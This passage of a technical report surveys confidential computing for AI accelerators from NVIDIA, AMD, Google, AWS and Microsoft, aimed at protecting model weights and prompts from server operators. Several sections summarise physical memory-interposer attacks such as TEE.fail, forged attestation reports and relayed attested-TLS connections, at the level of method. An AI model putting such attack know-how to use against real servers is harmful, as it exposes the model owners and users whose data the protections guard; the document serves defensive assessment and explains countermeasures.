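A customer who distrusts one CPU maker can therefore choose the other, at least for Hopper and the B200. The published pairings include no third CPU maker other than NVIDIA itself.

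### NVIDIA's own processors

NVIDIA makes two Arm-based server processors, Grace and its successor Vera. If either had a supported TEE, one vendor could provide both the CPU and GPU parts of the protection. NVIDIA's list for confidential containers includes neither processor.

Grace probably has no such TEE. TechSpot says that NVIDIA introduced confidential computing across CPU and GPU with Vera and did not offer it with Grace. Supermicro's *Secure AI* does advertise NVIDIA Confidential Computing for the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 36 Grace processors and 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. But the page gives a single set of features for this rack and a server that takes x86 processors. NVIDIA's own list is better evidence of what a customer can deploy.

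In a document on the Vera processor, NVIDIA announces support for TEEs in single-CPU deployments as well as in whole racks.

The kind of TEE Vera contains is less clear. Arm has its own design for confidential virtual machines, called CCA. NVIDIA's document describes Vera as compatible with Armv9.2, a version of Arm's instruction set, but does not mention CCA in connection with Vera's confidential computing. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) used an emulator to test software on CCA in September 2026 because no production hardware was available. A model owner would need to know which design Vera uses to judge how much outside scrutiny that design has had.

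NVIDIA also offers an option without a hypervisor. Confidential Bare Metal, launched on 21 October 2026, lets frontier model developers run their models on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers or other companies, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The model owner operates and verifies the environment, and NVIDIA describes the infrastructure provider as outside the trust boundary.

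Removing the hypervisor eliminates one route of attack, but the provider still has physical access to the machine, and the driver, keys and prompts are still in main memory. NVIDIA does not specify on its product page whether a CPU TEE protects that memory. Without one, the GPU would protect only part of the workload.

### The attacks on server memory

The CPU's half of the protection has failed in laboratory tests. In 2025 researchers disclosed WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on the memory of confidential servers. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

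TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. As Sakurai explains, current designs compute the encrypted value from the data, the memory address and a key, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted value. An observer cannot decrypt that value directly but can see that it has repeated. When a program handles only a small number of possible values, the observer can gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their meanings. TEE.fail uses this weakness to recover cryptographic keys from the way programs use them. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory, which lets the attacker bypass the processor's separation of programs.

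According to Intel (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to third-generation Xeon processors with older DDR4 memory. NVIDIA's list of supported hosts includes no Intel processor that old. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5 memory and affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. It therefore affects both Intel processors on the list, Emerald Rapids (fifth-generation Xeon) and Granite Rapids (Xeon 6).

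*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its ordinary software, and an operator has both.

The researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation reports, even though the server was fully up to date and Intel's system rated it as trusted. With this key, they could sign reports for confidential virtual machines that did not exist.

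Phala Network's dstack is a toolkit for running software in Intel confidential virtual machines, and applications built on it can also present NVIDIA attestation. The researchers combined their forged Intel reports with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Two applications, one hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA attestation while running without any TEE protection.

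The researchers could forge the Intel report, so they did not need to break a GPU or steal a key from one. The NVIDIA report had a valid signature and accurately described a GPU somewhere else. The only evidence connecting that report to the application came from software that the Intel report was supposed to verify, so the forgery made that evidence untrustworthy.

A thief can also attack a server at home and use its key to sign forged reports presented elsewhere. If a model owner's key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine, strong physical security at the model owner's data centre does not prevent this attack. Intel could revoke the stolen key's certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

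The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a cryptography program running in a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. A recent AMD feature hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not protect against someone watching the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting AMD's attestation key, so the demonstration with a borrowed GPU report applies only to Intel. Sakurai notes that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, which exposes them to this kind of attack.

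Protecting attestation keys better would not be enough. In a test on Secret, a blockchain network with confidential contracts, the researchers took an application's own key directly from protected memory, which gave them the network's master key without attacking Intel's attestation software. They have not shown that they can recover a language model's weights or a GPU's session keys this way. Weights would be harder to recover with a dictionary than the small, repeated values used in their attacks, but the key that decrypts the weights is a more plausible target.

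AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change the memory encryption in processors already sold.

A known hardware remedy is to change the encryption at every write, so that repeated data looks different each time. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers did this, but it protected at most 512 megabytes, while the server design covers up to a terabyte. Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

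The remaining defence is to keep attackers away from the machines, and to have the key server check where a machine is. Sakurai's proposal uses the unique identifier of each processor:

1. The organisation that runs a data centre records the identifier of each processor there and signs a certificate for it.
2. A remote party checks the processor's attestation report as usual.
3. The remote party compares the identifier in that evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate, and rejects the machine if they differ.

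A stolen Intel key does not defeat this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The check would have stopped the researchers from passing off their own server as one in a trusted data centre. It added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel TDX. AMD and Intel have similar schemes, though AMD's is mainly for cloud providers and Intel's covers only its own processors.

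All these schemes require some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was supposed to remove. They work well if a model owner rents guarded machines from a large cloud provider and mainly fears outsiders, but they offer little when the model runs in a customer's own data centre and the owner fears the customer. In that case, the customer would both sign the certificates and have access to the memory slots.

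### Attestation for the wrong connection

A second group of attacks, published in 2026, requires no interposer. A user's software normally reaches a confidential virtual machine over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. TLS confirms the identity of a service but not the hardware it runs on, so attested TLS adds evidence from the hardware. This evidence helps only if it describes the machine at the other end of that connection.

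Many designs send the evidence during the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. Sardar and colleagues modelled seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake in ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. None reliably tied the evidence to the keys that encrypt the data sent afterwards, so an attacker could relay evidence from a sound machine and the client would send its data to a different one.

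The vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697* describes an attack on Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, that requires the temporary private key the virtual machine used during the handshake. A software flaw or poor random numbers might expose this key. The record covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. Choosing the other CPU vendor would not have helped, because the fault was in the protocol both deployments used.

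Sardar and colleagues first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it in December. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's project for this kind of attestation archived its vulnerable code, and in September the software company Privasys moved two of its programs to a different design. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered two implementations vulnerable: Edgeless Systems' Contrast and one by Meta for its AI services.

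They recommend completing the handshake before attesting, with evidence tied to the connection's final keys. For Cocos AI, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures such as newer firmware and stricter attestation policies, but states that none is a complete workaround. *TLSLatch*, a system described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), instead ties the evidence to the server's contribution to the current key exchange and holds back sensitive data until the check succeeds. Its tests used a processor from the Chinese company Hygon, not one from Intel or AMD.

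The confidential computing company Anjuna argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells products in this field, but the distinction is sound. A service can fix this flaw in software, whereas fixing TEE.fail requires a new memory encryption engine.

Cocos AI's flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while TEE.fail has no score. Sardar and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. However, the missing score is weak evidence that TEE.fail matters less, because the attack has no entry in the vulnerability database, and Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop.

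A relayed connection to a GPU service makes the GPU's protection irrelevant. The user's software might check valid reports from an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, then encrypt the prompt for an attacker's machine that has neither. A model owner's key server could send the decryption key to such a machine in the same way.

### Tying the two reports together

Intel's client collects separate evidence from the CPU and the GPU, so Intel's combined token does not by itself prove that the two are in the same computer. The random number in the GPU report rules out an old report but does not show which computer contains the GPU.

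A stronger design would use a field in the CPU's report that the virtual machine can fill with a value of its choice. AMD's firmware signs this value without interpreting it, as Sardar and colleagues note. Software in the virtual machine could request a report from the GPU it has a session with, hash that report and put the hash in the field. The key server would recompute the hash and reject any other GPU's report. If the hash also covered the keys of the current connection, the same check could detect a relay.

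This would stop a dishonest host from substituting a report from another machine's GPU, if the CPU TEE is sound and the software inside it checks which GPU it is using. It would not stop the attack that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated, because someone who can forge the CPU report can also fill in the correct hash for a borrowed GPU report.

A link in the other direction, in which the GPU signs a value from the virtual machine, would help only a little. An attacker who owns a genuine GPU could attach it to an unprotected computer and have it sign whatever value the key server checks for. The GPU could block this only by verifying the CPU's attestation itself, and a forged report would pass that check too.

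A list of approved machines would protect better against forgery. Intel's sample token includes each GPU's unique identifier, so a model owner could extend Sakurai's method from processors to GPUs and approve specific combinations of the two. A key stolen from an unlisted server or a report from an unlisted GPU would then be useless. An attacker with physical access to a listed server could still read its memory, and linking the reports would not fix a flaw in the GPU's own firewall.

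## AMD Instinct GPUs and the open standard for attaching devices

AMD's newest Instinct GPUs attach to confidential virtual machines through TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), a shared standard that any maker of processors or devices can implement, whereas NVIDIA uses its own method. AMD helped develop TDISP with PCI-SIG, the industry body responsible for PCIe.

TDISP removes the need for the bounce buffer that NVIDIA's GPUs use. Without TDISP, an AMD processor treats every device request as if it came from the host, so the device can reach only memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. With TDISP, the virtual machine can check a device and then give it access to private memory.

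### How TDISP admits a device

Two security managers, one on the host and one inside the device, carry out most of the attachment procedure. On AMD servers, the host's manager is the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor separate from the main cores. AMD (2023) describes the procedure in a white paper on SEV-TIO, its processor-side support for TDISP.

1. **Identify the device.** The Secure Processor opens an SPDM session with the device, which proves its identity with a chain of certificates. The host's ordinary software carries the messages, but cannot read or alter them once the session has its keys.
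2. **Encrypt the link.** The two managers use this session to agree on keys for IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), the part of the PCIe standard that protects traffic on the link. Only the device and the processor's PCIe port hold these keys, so a switch or probe between them sees only encrypted data.
3. **Lock the configuration.** The host sets up the device and asks the Secure Processor to assign it to a virtual machine. The device enters a locked state, in which it cannot access memory and the host cannot change any setting that affects security.
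4. **Check the evidence.** The virtual machine collects the device's certificates and attestation report from the Secure Processor. It also collects an interface report, which shows where the device's control registers appear in memory. The virtual machine can judge this evidence itself or ask a remote party to do so.
5. **Admit the device.** If the virtual machine accepts the evidence, the device enters its running state and the processor lets it access private memory.

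The device's configuration has to be locked before it is checked. Otherwise, a dishonest host could present a sound configuration, wait for approval and then move the device's registers to different addresses. Under TDISP, such a change after the lock puts the device into an error state, and the device has to start the process again.

The host can still take the device away at any time, for example if the virtual machine stops responding. The device must erase any data the virtual machine left on it before another virtual machine can use it.

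### What SEV-TIO does on the processor

AMD's processors keep a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. SEV-TIO adds a second table that records which virtual machine each device belongs to. The Secure Processor writes this table, and the hypervisor cannot change it.

The IOMMU, the unit that translates memory addresses for devices, compares the two tables. When a GPU assigned to virtual machine A requests a page of memory, the IOMMU looks up the GPU's assignment and allows the request only if A owns the page or the page is shared.

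The driver sends commands to the GPU's registers through memory addresses, so a hypervisor that redirected those addresses could intercept the commands. SEV-TIO treats the registers as private memory. After the virtual machine checks their addresses against the interface report, the Secure Processor marks the pages containing them as validated. If the hypervisor later changes a page's entry in the ownership table, the page loses that mark and the next access to it causes an error inside the virtual machine.

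This design stores the link keys more safely than NVIDIA's current design does. IDE keys stay in hardware at the two ends of the link, whereas NVIDIA's driver keeps its session keys in the virtual machine's memory. An attacker who could only read that memory would therefore not find the IDE keys, but could still read the prompts and the key to the weights.

SEV-TIO also partly solves the problem of matching a GPU report to the right computer. The Secure Processor fetches the report over its own session with the attached device, so the virtual machine can identify the device that produced it, but a forged CPU report would still defeat the check.

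AMD expects direct access to improve speed because it removes a step that copies the data, but the 2023 paper gives no measurements. It describes design goals and states that finished products may differ. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (April 2026) describes Trusted I/O as available on EPYC 9005 processors, depending on the platform and the device.

### Intel's counterpart and the state of Linux

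Intel's equivalent of SEV-TIO is TDX Connect, which Intel describes as its processor-side implementation of TDISP 1.0. Arm supports TDISP through CCA, its design for confidential virtual machines. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) reports that AMD runs the host's security manager as firmware on a separate processor, while Intel and Arm run it as software in a protected mode of the main processor.

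Williams submitted the first part of TDISP support for Linux 6.19. It covered only link encryption, and only for AMD, although developers had also written Intel and Arm versions. Link encryption alone can stop a probe from reading PCIe traffic, but it does not give a device access to private memory.

Link encryption is the first of four phases proposed for the TDISP code that AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V developers are building together. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, listed the phases in February with AMD's patches for the second:

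1. encrypt the PCIe link
2. let the virtual machine lock and accept a device, and read its interface report
3. enable secure access to registers and private memory, with changes to Linux's hypervisor
4. add device attestation, with certificates and measurements.

With the February patches, an administrator inside the virtual machine locks a device by writing to one system file and accepts it by writing to another. Linux then stops forcing that device to use a bounce buffer. But certificates and measurements are part of the fourth phase, so the patches do not yet provide the virtual machine with the evidence needed to check the device's firmware.

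Support in the main version of Linux seems to have progressed little after that. The Linux kernel's log (2026) for its confidential computing drivers shows no SEV-TIO support for virtual machines added between June and mid-August. As of the fifth test version of Linux 7.2, the kernel's history of its core TDISP file (2025) contains no change after November 2025. Later kernels may have more support, since the current test version by 8 November was Torvalds's *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026).

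Intel was no further along. Xu (2026), in a patch series also titled *PCI/TSM*, aimed to get TDX Connect into Linux 7.1 but called that target "quite aggressive". According to the copy on LWN, the series covers only link encryption. Developers were still discussing it in July (Tng, 2026). Arm's patches for the virtual machine's side, *coco/TSM* (K.V, 2026), were a request for comments in April.

AMD publishes its own source tree with the host and virtual machine code, so a large laboratory with kernel engineers could build from that instead of waiting for the main version of Linux. It would then have to maintain security-critical code that the wider Linux community had not yet accepted.

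The GPU needs driver support too. *AMD's Linux kernel patches* (Tom's Hardware) reports that AMD has submitted patches that probably prepare Linux for the MI430 and MI450 series. The patches enable components that any use of the GPU requires, such as the memory controller and interrupt handler, so they are not evidence of a working confidential mode.

### MI300, MI350 and the MI350P card

According to AMD's April paper, the MI400 family "extends the confidential AI trusted domain to encompass the GPU, via TDISP". This implies that the earlier MI300 and MI350 families remain outside that domain. If so, a laboratory that wanted to keep a model confidential on an MI355X would need a weaker arrangement, such as Anthropic's loader, which passes decrypted data to an accelerator that has no TEE.

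The MI350P is a version of the MI350 on a standard PCIe card, for companies that want to add GPUs to servers they already own. It has 144 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least seven cards. The product brief from AMD (2026) lists these security features:

- secure boot
- secure update and recovery
- DICE identity and attestation, which verify that the GPU is genuine
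- isolation between customers who share a GPU
- encrypted GPU communication.

DICE is a standard method for giving a device an identity that depends on its firmware. At each stage of start-up, the device combines a secret with a hash of the next piece of firmware to derive a new secret. Altered firmware therefore produces different keys. NVIDIA's H100 derives its attestation key in a similar way.

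The brief also lists "Confidential AI using AMD SEV" for customers who combine the card with an EPYC 9005 processor. SEV protects the virtual machine's memory on the processor. The brief does not mention TDISP or encryption of the GPU's own memory, and it does not specify which communication the card encrypts. A customer could therefore have a genuine confidential virtual machine and a genuine GPU but no documented barrier between the host and the weights in the GPU's memory.

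### MI400 and the Helios rack

AMD launched the MI400 series in July 2026. It includes the MI455X, which AMD sells in the Helios rack for large AI models, and the MI430X for scientific computing and national AI projects. A Helios brief from AMD (2026) lists a DICE identity for each device, device and runtime attestation, memory encryption, "universal link encryption" and protection for workloads that span several GPUs. The launch statement from AMD (2026) also lists secure boot.

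According to AMD's white paper on CDNA 5, the architecture of the MI455X, the GPU has a root of trust in its silicon (a built-in starting point for checking firmware), supports SPDM, and has a TEE with Trusted I/O. These are the features TDISP requires on the device side.

Each Helios tray holds four MI455X GPUs and one EPYC processor, and a rack holds 18 trays. Each GPU has 432 gigabytes of memory, so a tray has about 1.7 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fit in one tray and leave about 700 gigabytes for the KV cache and other data. In principle, one processor could therefore host the confidential virtual machine for a model of that size.

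Even this single-tray model would send intermediate results outside its tray, because Helios routes all traffic between GPUs through 12 switches elsewhere in the rack. Each switch connects to all 72 GPUs, and a separate processor in each switch tray helps manage that tray's two switches. An operator who controlled the switches could read or alter this traffic if it were not encrypted.

AMD puts a cryptographic unit in each GPU's network interface to encrypt traffic between GPUs with AES-256-GCM. When a virtual machine uses several GPUs, its protected area extends to all of them. This resembles the encrypted NVLink on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. AMD describes the encryption as optional, so a model owner would need the attestation report to show that it is on. The white paper does not list the report's contents.

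The connection to the host is harder to assess. TDISP and IDE are PCIe standards, but the MI455X connects to its processor over Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link. The GPU uses PCIe or UALink, another interconnect, for its network cards. AMD's April paper says that the MI400 family uses TDISP, and the phrase "universal link encryption" suggests that Infinity Fabric is encrypted too. The white paper doesn't explain how TDISP works over Infinity Fabric or what encrypts the link.

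Infinity Fabric also gives the processor direct, cached access to the GPU's memory. AMD presents this as an efficient way to share data such as KV caches. In confidential mode, something has to stop the hypervisor from using the same route to read the KV cache or the model weights. SEV-TIO's ownership checks might do this, but AMD does not describe the mechanism in the white paper.

"Memory encryption" in the Helios brief is also ambiguous. It could mean the GPU's memory or only the CPU's, which EPYC already encrypts. Even if the GPU's memory is unencrypted, a probe would be hard to attach because the memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU.

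### A checklist for a working second source

Before trusting a chip with its weights, a model owner needs documentation of the confidential mode, drivers that support it, and published firmware measurements that a key server should accept. The owner also needs somewhere to run the model, outside scrutiny of the design, and a measurement of how much that mode slows the model down. The table compares NVIDIA's GPUs and AMD's MI400 series on these requirements.

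| Requirement | NVIDIA | AMD MI400 series |
|---|---|---|
| Documented confidential mode | Found | Announced: AMD lists the features but explains little of the design |
| Released driver support | Found | Not found: Linux encrypts the link, but the remaining patches were still pending when last checked |
| Public verifier with reference measurements | Found: NVIDIA's remote service and local verifier | Not checked |
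| Cloud that rents it in confidential mode | Found: Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud | Not checked |
| Independent security study | Found: Gu and colleagues, on the H100 | Not checked |
| Published benchmark | Found: NVIDIA's own speed tests | Not checked |

Items marked "not checked" may still exist. AMD's white paper and Helios brief name no verifier service, confidential cloud offering or outside study of the GPU. The performance figures in both documents are theoretical peaks and don't show how confidential mode affects performance. AMD's April paper lists four large clouds that offer confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, but this is not evidence that any of them rents out confidential Instinct GPUs.

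The missing driver support is the clearest obstacle, since no chip can join a confidential virtual machine without software on both sides. A verifier is almost as important. A key server could confirm that AMD had signed a GPU's report, but without reference measurements it could not determine whether the firmware was current or an old version with a known flaw.

Helios is also very new, so outside researchers have had little time to examine it. The study of the H100 appeared years after NVIDIA released that GPU, and it still could not trace the path that weights and prompts take. On present evidence, a model owner can use AMD as a second source of computing capacity but should treat its confidential mode as unproven.

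### The case for an open standard

AMD's main argument for TDISP is that a host can support any device that follows the standard. Without a standard, each GPU maker needs its own protocol for working with each kind of confidential virtual machine. Three processor designs and four accelerators could then require 12 separate integrations, whereas a standard would require only seven implementations, one for each product.

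TDISP, the open standard for attaching devices, could increase vendor diversity by letting buyers choose a GPU and a processor separately. A buyer worried about flaws in SEV-SNP could attach a TDISP device to an Intel host with TDX Connect. AMD makes a similar argument for the rest of Helios, whose Ethernet networking, rack design and software are meant to free customers from proprietary systems. Developers from AMD, Intel and Arm already share the core TDISP code in Linux.

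Even with a common interface, the model owner's key server would need separate reference values and rules for judging AMD and NVIDIA devices, because each vendor decides what its attestation report measures. The server would also have to trust each vendor's certificates.

Standards can also create shared weaknesses. The flaw in attested TLS affected services on both AMD and Intel processors because those services used the same kind of protocol. A mistake in TDISP could expose several vendors' devices. The shared Linux code on the host is less of a concern because it only carries messages and TDISP does not require trust in it. Code inside the virtual machine must be trusted, so a bug there could affect every vendor that relies on it.

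### One company for both halves

TDISP allows a processor and GPU to come from different vendors, but AMD's largest system, Helios, does not yet offer that option. AMD developed its MI455X GPU together with its EPYC 9006 processor, and every Helios tray contains an EPYC. The MI350P fits a standard PCIe slot, but AMD describes confidential computing on it only with its own EPYC 9005 processor.

A customer who trusts AMD has one fewer company to worry about, but AMD designs both the GPU and the Secure Processor that is supposed to check it. A stolen signing key, a design error the chips share or a government order to AMD could undermine both. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has the same weakness. When an NVIDIA GPU runs on an Intel or AMD host, the two chips at least come from different companies.

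An Instinct GPU would also inherit the weaknesses of its host. Link encryption protects data on its way to the processor, but the data then enters ordinary server memory, where the TEE.fail attack works. Helios trays use socketed DDR5 modules, the type of memory the attack targets. AMD says recent generations of SEV use 256-bit AES-XTS, but this still produces the repeated values that TEE.fail exploits. Chuang and colleagues tested AMD's Zen 5 processors, so the Zen 6 processors in Helios would need a separate test.

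The choice of host processor also determines how much diversity AMD would add as a second vendor. Helios would rely on AMD's processors, as NVIDIA GPUs in Azure do. Google's TPU 8tx also uses AMD EPYC hosts, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Pairing Helios with NVIDIA GPUs on Intel hosts would avoid that overlap.

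## Google TPUs and other cloud-built accelerators

NVIDIA and AMD sell accelerators to cloud companies, so the firm that designs the chip is usually not the firm that operates it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators for their own data centres. A customer who wants to hide a model from one of these companies therefore depends on that company's own chip, and perhaps on evidence the company signs. Google's TPU 8tx partly avoids this problem because AMD supplies the protection on the host processor.

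### What Google has announced

Google announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026 for confidential inference and small-scale training. Google Cloud aims it at governments and regulated businesses that run proprietary models on their most sensitive data. Requests from such customers helped drive the design, according to EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026).

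The 8tx uses the silicon of the TPU 8t, which Google introduced in April for large-scale training. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx replaces Google's Arm-based Axion host processor with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC and switches to Boardfly, a lower-latency network Google developed for the TPU 8i, to connect the chips.

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) protects host memory and works with the TPU to include it in the protected environment. TechRadar, citing AMD, reports that the system checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. TDISP works in much the same way, but the launch coverage does not mention that standard.

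AMD says these measures cover prompts, weights and intermediate data in host memory and in transit between the processor and the TPU. It does not make the same claim for traffic between TPUs. The Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, which TechRadar cites, reports that each chip has 216 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least five chips. Those chips would constantly exchange data derived from users' prompts. If the Boardfly links between them are unencrypted, someone who can tap the links could read that data, as they could on NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper servers.

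Google claims that the 8tx has up to two times lower latency than the TPU 8t, with almost no loss of performance. The comparison reveals little about how much confidentiality affects performance, because the two systems also have different networks and host processors. EconoTimes notes that Google did not give the test conditions. A useful test would run the same model on an 8tx with the protection on and then off.

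ServerNews' *Google представила ИИ-ускорители TPU 8tx и TPU 8i Max* (2026) reports that the 8tx is also meant to let an organisation fine-tune a model on private data, distil a large model into a smaller one, or train an agent by reinforcement learning without transferring sensitive data between clusters. Each transfer would require another protected environment and another key release.

Customers cannot yet rely on any of this. Google's product page describes the 8tx as "Coming soon", and Google had published no price or shipping date by 12 November. TechRadar found that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. AMD says the cloud provider or server maker has to enable its security features, so an EPYC host alone is not evidence of protection.

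### What Google has not explained

The product page and launch coverage do not answer several questions that a model owner would need to settle before releasing a key:

- Who signs the TPU's evidence, and can a customer check it without using a Google service?
- Which firmware measurements should a key server accept?
- Does the TPU encrypt its own memory or its traffic with other TPUs?
- How many TPUs can belong to one confidential virtual machine?
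- Which version of SEV does the host use?

Who signs the evidence matters most. AMD certifies the keys that sign SEV-SNP reports, so if the 8tx uses SEV-SNP, Google could not forge the host's report merely by controlling the server. The TPU's evidence probably traces back to Google, which designs the chip. A customer would then be well protected against a rogue Google administrator or an intruder, but less protected if Google itself approved firmware that leaks data. Google could reduce this risk by publishing measurements and letting outsiders inspect the firmware.

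### Why Google chose EPYC over Axion

The rest of the generation uses Axion, which Google Cloud says removed data-preparation delays that had left TPUs idle. Vahdat adds that using its own processor lets Google optimise the whole system for performance and efficiency. Google gives up some control over the system with the 8tx.

Google has not directly explained why. In its public statements, it says the pairing offers hardware-enforced protection with low latency. AMD's announcement, as Gibson reports it, adds compatibility with x86 software. AMD also says that Google's security experts have reviewed AMD's security processor firmware in depth, and that several of Google's confidential services already rely on SEV.

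TechRadar infers that Google chose EPYC because Google's audited confidential computing runs only on x86 processors. Google's list of supported confidential virtual machines includes those using AMD SEV and Intel TDX but none on Axion, and a new Axion design would have needed its own security review. Arm's CCA design still had no production hardware in September 2026, which supports this explanation.

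This explains the choice of x86 but not the choice of AMD over Intel, since Google supports both. Familiarity may have helped, because Google already offered fifth-generation EPYC processors with SEV in its G4 machines and had used AMD's protection alongside TPUs in one of its own services since 2025.

ServeTheHome, whose account TechRadar summarises, gives a simpler reason for choosing this EPYC generation over the newer Venice. The TPU 8t connects to its host over PCIe 5.0, so Venice's faster PCIe 6.0 link would not increase the accelerator's bandwidth. ServeTheHome also connects the decision to Google's schedule for qualifying hardware in 2027.

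### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google's TPU business now has nearly 100 customers, and some install the chips in their own data centres, according to Vahdat. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx this way. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs in its cloud, although that announcement was not specific to the 8tx.

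These arrangements change who must be denied access. If a bank runs a developer's model on an 8tx in its own building, the developer wants to hide the weights from the bank, which has physical access to the machine. According to TechRadar, Lohmeyer argues that an 8tx would make it harder for the site's operators to get at sensitive data.

His argument is reasonable if the operator controls only the software, but weaker if the operator can open the server. Fifth-generation EPYC processors use Zen 5 cores, and the TEE.fail attack has recovered keys from a Zen 5 processor. If an 8tx loads models as NVIDIA deployments usually do, the key to the weights would pass through the memory that TEE.fail targets. A developer would therefore need some assurance about who has physical access to the machine.

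### An earlier TPU service that checks itself

Private AI Compute, Google's first attempt to keep data private on TPUs, shows why it matters who checks the evidence. Launched in November 2025, it runs Gemini models for Google's own features, including some on Pixel phones. According to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025), Google promised that no one but the user could access their personal data, "not even Google".

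Google's Private AI Compute service uses Trillium, the company's sixth-generation TPU. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the part that runs the model as a "hardened TPU platform" with properties comparable to those of a typical TEE. Nobody can open a command shell on it, and it runs only approved software. Other parts of the service run in AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines.

1. The user's device sends its traffic through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address from Google.
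2. The device opens an encrypted connection to a front-end server in an AMD virtual machine and checks that server's attestation.
3. The front-end server opens further encrypted connections to the servers that handle the request, including those with TPUs. At each connection, both servers check each other's credentials.
4. The TPU server runs the model. The system discards the user's data when the session ends.

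The device checks only the first server and relies on that server to have connected to trustworthy ones. A server gets its credentials when its attestation matches reference values that Google keeps internally. The server's evidence traces back to Titan, Google's own security chip, and a Google service decides whether to issue the key. The user therefore has no independent evidence about the TPU.

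Outsiders can check some of this. Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a public ledger before they handle traffic, so it would be harder to replace one secretly. It also gave the security firm NCC Group access to programs and source code. NCC Group concluded that Google had limited the risk of exposure well, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose the data. Roughly the same limit applies to any system in which the operator checks itself.

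Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. Other model owners still could not use Private AI Compute, because it serves Google's features and models. Companies can rent Trillium chips, but without the service's protections.

### Isolation without a customer's check: AWS Trainium

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out its Trainium accelerators in servers built on Nitro. Nitro moves storage, networking and management from the main processor to separate cards, leaving only a small hypervisor on the server. AWS says its staff cannot log in to these servers or read a customer's memory. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine AWS's claims.

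This is operator isolation. It can be strong, and it covers a virtual machine that uses Trainium without requiring a special mode on the chip. But the customer's confidence comes from AWS's documents, an audit of the design and a contract, none of which is evidence about the particular server that holds the customer's weights. If AWS installed different firmware on that server, the customer would need a signed measurement to notice.

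AWS does offer attestation for software. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer creates inside another, with no storage or outside network connection of its own. Nitro signs the enclave's attestation document, which the customer's key server can check before releasing a key. Enclaves cannot use accelerators, but in 2025 AWS extended this kind of attestation to whole virtual machines. A model owner could use the extension to confirm which inference program a virtual machine started.

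Renting an AWS Trainium server differs from renting an NVIDIA GPU in Azure in who signs the attestation evidence. Microsoft operates the Azure machine, but AMD's key signs the report on the processor and NVIDIA's key the report on the GPU. Microsoft would need one of those companies' keys, or a flaw in their hardware, to produce a false report. On a Trainium server, AWS designs the accelerator, operates the machine and signs the evidence. Its attestation helps protect against a customer's own administrators or a thief with stolen passwords, but gives little protection from AWS as a company.

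In 2024, AWS announced plans to encrypt data on its way from a customer to Trainium2, which would reduce the number of components that handle readable data. A customer would still have to ask AWS whether the chip signs its own attestation report and whether anyone outside AWS can check it. Until AWS answers both questions, a laboratory that puts model weights on Trainium should assume it is trusting AWS's isolation.

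That may be an acceptable choice. A laboratory that mainly fears outside hackers may trust AWS more than a newly designed confidential mode. Anthropic's loader design involves a similar compromise. The choice is harder to defend if the laboratory wants protection from a state that could compel the operator to cooperate.

### Microsoft Maia, Intel and Huawei Ascend

Microsoft built its Maia accelerators mainly to run its own AI services. In 2024 it said the first version, Maia 100, was well suited to confidential computing because it encrypts its network links with AES-GCM. Link encryption would protect intermediate results as they travel between chips, but it does not stop the host from accessing a chip's memory or give customers an attestation report to check. Azure's confidential machines for outside customers use NVIDIA GPUs.

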